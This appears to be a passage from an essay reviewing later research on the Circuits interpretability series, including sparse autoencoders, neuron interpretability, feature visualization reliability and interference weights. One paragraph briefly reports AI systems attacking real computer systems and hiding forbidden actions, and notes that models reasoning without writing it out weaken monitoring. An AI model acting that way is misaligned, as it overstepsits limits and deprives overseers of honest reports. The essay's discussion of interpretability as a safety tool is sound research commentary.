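Real explanations scored modestly. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". Participants guessed that code for strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss. The defender's best example was a component in the small language model GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying. A loose explanation accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific one for 30–40%. (The 55% that the series reported for 3b:379 isn't comparable, because it measures what the neuron fires for and not what the network loses without it.)

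The skeptics thought even a high score could mislead. GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4 by this measure, so an explanation could cover most of GPT-4's performance and still leave out everything that makes it smarter than a very weak model. One participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, and concluded that a useful explanation needs to cover about 99%.

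The defender found this compelling but doubted the threshold. The differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places, and explaining an important part of a behavior can be useful. Replacing a component also disturbs the rest of the model, which can make a good explanation look bad. But the defender was pessimistic about ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature of a model, which would need something like 99.9%.

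This bears directly on Olah's original challenge to understand one network completely. The skeptics still thought it was reasonable to put some resources into the field. They also thought Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went too far by extending pessimism about reverse engineering to less ambitious ways of studying a model's internals.

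### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The larger laboratories have since moved toward less ambitious approaches. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still argued that understanding mechanisms would help people monitor and control AI. The review, whose co-authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Stephen Casper of MIT, appeared in a journal in September 2025. By December, Nanda's team had announced that it was giving up ambitious reverse engineering in favor of what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) called pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and tries to solve them directly.

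*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with those who have given up on fully understanding models. It argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

Anthropic's change of course matters more for the series' legacy because its interpretability team publishes the successor to the Circuits thread. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

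Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

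Lindsey still thinks looking inside networks is useful. The team needs to do it more than before, but can't wait for a complete account of how networks work. This weakens the old reply that understanding must come first, at least if that means complete understanding.

Some researchers have become more optimistic about the series' original method. Cammarata now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early and that its prospects may be far better than he had feared. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also argue that the usual objections to neurons look weaker when you examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output.

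Experiments can address three narrow points in dispute: whether the neuron is the right unit to study, whether feature visualizations and dataset examples reliably show what a neuron does, and whether the same features and circuits recur across networks. They can't determine how long a laboratory can wait for full understanding.

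## What later experiments show on the disputed points

By 2023 many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the unit to study. The reason, according to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), was that many neurons are polysemantic. The paper's first example was the InceptionV1 neuron from *Zoom In* that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Anthropic's researchers instead studied features they extracted with sparse autoencoders.

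### Splitting neurons into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer. It takes the layer's activity x, a list of numbers, and approximates it as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder usually has several times more features than the layer has neurons. In the standard version, training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, λ Σ fᵢ(x). A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

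In the earlier example, one neuron fires for poodles and cars, and another fires for terriers and cars. A car sets both neurons to 1. The autoencoder could describe this as a poodle plus a terrier, with a total activity of 2. It could also use a single car feature pointing halfway between the two neurons, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The car feature has the lower total activity, so the penalty favors it. But the autoencoder would still label a poodle next to a terrier as a car.

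Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the five early layers that the series had cataloged, then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoders' features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles where the original family had gaps. Olah's group had been unable to categorize one neuron in the second layer. The autoencoders separated its responses into features for brightness gradients at several angles, color contrast and more complex line patterns.

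One neuron responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature that still responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. In these, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. This fits superposition, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton called the paper a very early report and didn't try to show that its examples were typical.

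Bozoukov (2025) then studied the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using a variant that allows exactly 32 active features at a time. In most of these layers, the 5×5 branch specialized in animals. The features in mixed4b were mainly about pose and position, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e were mainly about species. In mixed4d, the 5×5 branch held between 0.4 and 0.6 of a typical animal feature.

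That range is hard to judge because Bozoukov gives no baseline. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, so a random direction would have about 12% of its squared length there, or about 35% of its length. If Bozoukov measured length rather than squared length, 0.4 is barely above the 0.35 expected by chance. The examples still suggest specialization, but much less strongly than the earlier finding that all 30 curve neurons were in one branch.

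Tidy features don't prove much by themselves, since autoencoders can also find them in networks with random weights. Older evidence favors neurons. If you rotate a layer so that each new unit mixes many neurons, the units match human concepts less well, even though the layer remains just as good for classification. As evidence against neurons, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable.

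### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata attributed the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's later layers to ordinary problems with its architecture, made worse by weak tools. This was nearly the opposite of what the field had concluded. He redesigned the network without changing its size or training data, and the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

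If you accept Cammarata's judgment of what is easy to interpret, this shows that a network of that size doesn't have to be messy. But the neurons he finds easy to interpret are in a different network from the one the series studied. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although he thought even the worst neurons responded only to related things.

He also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. *Zoom In* had used feature visualizations to argue against a shared property of this kind. Someone could test his new reading the way the group tested curves, by drawing V shapes that look like neither a cat nor a car. If the neuron barely responds to them, the reading is wrong.

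For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

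How many meanings a neuron has depends largely on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and regards the result as one neuron with offshoots. You could also say that the neuron has two meanings and that recursive generalization explains how it got them. He concedes that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations, and doesn't think a single score matters much.

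The news report also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

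*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict Cammarata, since each of those neurons could still have one clear function. It does mean that a complete explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans to.

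Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, so autoencoder features would not necessarily give a shorter explanation.

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons by what they output rather than by what activates them. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activity and adds the result to a running total that all the layers share, so its inputs change only the strength and sign of what it adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, but its output is just "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

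Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used neurons to steer a model's behavior. Neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they add worked about as well as trained methods. This is better evidence than a convincing description because it comes from changing the model and observing the result.

Most of these numbers can be true together because they measure different things. Gorton looked at what activates neurons in the early layers of an image network. Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles in a language model, and Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of sampled cases, judged by output. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers another way to reconcile the results. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running total, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons,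 partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

The real conflict is over what causes polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. The double-curve neuron would be a good test of whether superposition does. Cammarata rejected the old car example because no later neuron recovers the car from the dog neurons. If superposition explains the double-curve neuron, some neuron in the next layer should combine it with others to recover a curve at one angle. If none does, Gorton's split may come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

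### How far to trust the pictures

The earliest experiment on the series' main tools used InceptionV1 itself. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that excite a neuron strongly and pictures that excite it least. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

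Feature visualizations carry information, but less than the dataset examples that the researchers included as a simple baseline. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier for participants than random ones, which somewhat weakens the suspicion of cherry-picking. But the first experiment had only 10 participants and the second 23, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

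The task also favored photographs because the two test images were photographs too. The series used visualizations mainly to answer other questions, such as whether a dog neuron responds to the snout or the fur, and a participant could pick out the photograph with the dog without knowing the answer.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on nine networks, collecting over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of one million. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were harder. For every network, participants scored higher with photographs than with visualizations. Their scores with photographs were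 around 80%, but fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme test images.

This fits badly with Cammarata's view that architectural improvements since InceptionV1 have made networks more readable. But the two measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues had crowd workers guess from extreme pictures, while Cammarata examined neurons at length with better tools. His redesigned network is online, so someone could run the 2023 test on it. If crowd workers scored no higher than on the original, the improvement would look much less impressive.

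Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a feature visualization can be wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images that feature visualization produces. The circuit passes on the response of, for example, a feather neuron when the input is a photograph and a donut neuron when it is a synthetic image. Visualizing the circuit's output therefore produces a donut, although in photographs that output responds only to feathers. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

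A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues matters more here because it used the unmodified InceptionV1, the network that the series studied. They made visualizations for its output classes and checked whether, for example, the cat visualization activates the same neurons as photographs of cats do. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and scored higher only in the last third.

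That is a bad result for visualizations of whole classes. It's less clear what it means for a curve detector in mixed3b, only a few layers from the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the last layer, because there they knew what each neuron should detect. The same check on the curve detectors would be more relevant to the series, and it could use drawn curves in place of the known classes.

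They also proved that the problem is general. A visualization shows you where a function f is highest, and a second can show you where it is lowest. For an arbitrary neural network, this guarantees nothing better than guessing the midpoint for every other image, with an error of up to

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The reason is that for any network, there is another with the same highest and lowest points that behaves very differently in between. But the proof concerns the worst case, and the 82% that Borowski's participants reached shows that trained networks are not the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always together with other evidence. The articles on curves largely did this, but for most other neurons, the series had little evidence beyond a visualization and some photographs.

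### Whether large weights matter

Voss and colleagues had admitted that they usually read only the largest weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson tested how safe that is. They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote its computation as about 331 million direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between readable parts such as input tokens, learned features and predicted tokens.

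The largest of these weights from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the predicted next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The weight exists because the model represents many connections in a small shared space, where some of them interfere with each other.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight on two properties. Its helpfulness is how much the model's error rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output at all, for better or worse:

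effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the variance is weighted by the model's own probabilities p. A weight that raises every score equally has no variance and no effect. The same is true of a large weight toward a token that the model would never choose.

Weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful and easy to understand, while for "IN" the largest was noise. Effectiveness indicated better than size which weights were helpful, and the most effective weights overwhelmingly were. The researchers could remove the least effective 70% and raise the error by only about 0.01, from about 3.33 at the end of training. Even so, tens of millions of helpful weights remained in the single-layer model.

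These results don't transfer directly to the series, which mostly examined weights between neurons in neighboring layers of an image network. But the series also multiplied weights together across InceptionV1's bottlenecks, which produces virtual weights, so some of the large weights it showed could be interference. The curve circuit is fairly safe from this doubt because the handwritten version works. A sensible-looking weight is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021 if nobody has rebuilt or removed the connection. Measuring effectiveness for the published circuits would show which connections matter.

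One way around the problem is to train networks with fewer weights to read. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then extracted small circuits for particular tasks. In Turner and colleagues' summary, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models improved the tradeoff. A replication by Drori found that the resulting circuits can be small and readable but still misrepresent what the model computes, so even a clean diagram needs to be tested by removing or changing its parts.

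### Whether features recur

None of these experiments directly tests universality. Zimmermann and colleagues compared how well people could predict neurons' behavior in nine networks, but they didn't test whether the networks had learned the same features. Neurons in two networks can be equally readable but represent different features. Bozoukov found similar features in the same kind of branch in successive layers, but only within InceptionV1.

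Cammarata trained versions of his redesigned network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout, but their neurons differed with size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. The periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined would therefore need entries that split as networks grow. Early features such as curves may be more stable, but the car example isn't evidence either way.

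Gorton's extra curve detectors show why comparing networks by their neurons alone can mislead. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that InceptionV1 lacks detectors for certain angles. If another network had neurons for those angles, the two would seem to differ even though both represent the same curves. A good test of whether networks share features and circuits would therefore involve choosing a handful of features in advance, looking for them in both neurons and combinations of neurons across networks with different designs and training data, and checking whether similar weights build them. If the features recurred but the weights didn't, the weaker claim that networks share features would hold, but the stronger claim that they share circuits would not.

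Schubert and colleagues also hoped that neuroscientists would find high-low frequency detectors in animals. Ding and colleagues found similar neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Each neuron's receptive field (the patch of the scene it responds to) has two parts. One part responds best to a fixed pattern, while the other responds to a texture even when it shifts. The border between them tends to follow object boundaries where fine detail meets coarse. This suggests a similar role in finding the edges of objects, but the match isn't exact, because the detectors in InceptionV1 mostly ignore the angle of the texture on both sides. A more direct test would be to show the mice fine texture next to coarse texture and then swap the sides. A true high-low frequency detector should respond to one arrangement and not to the other.
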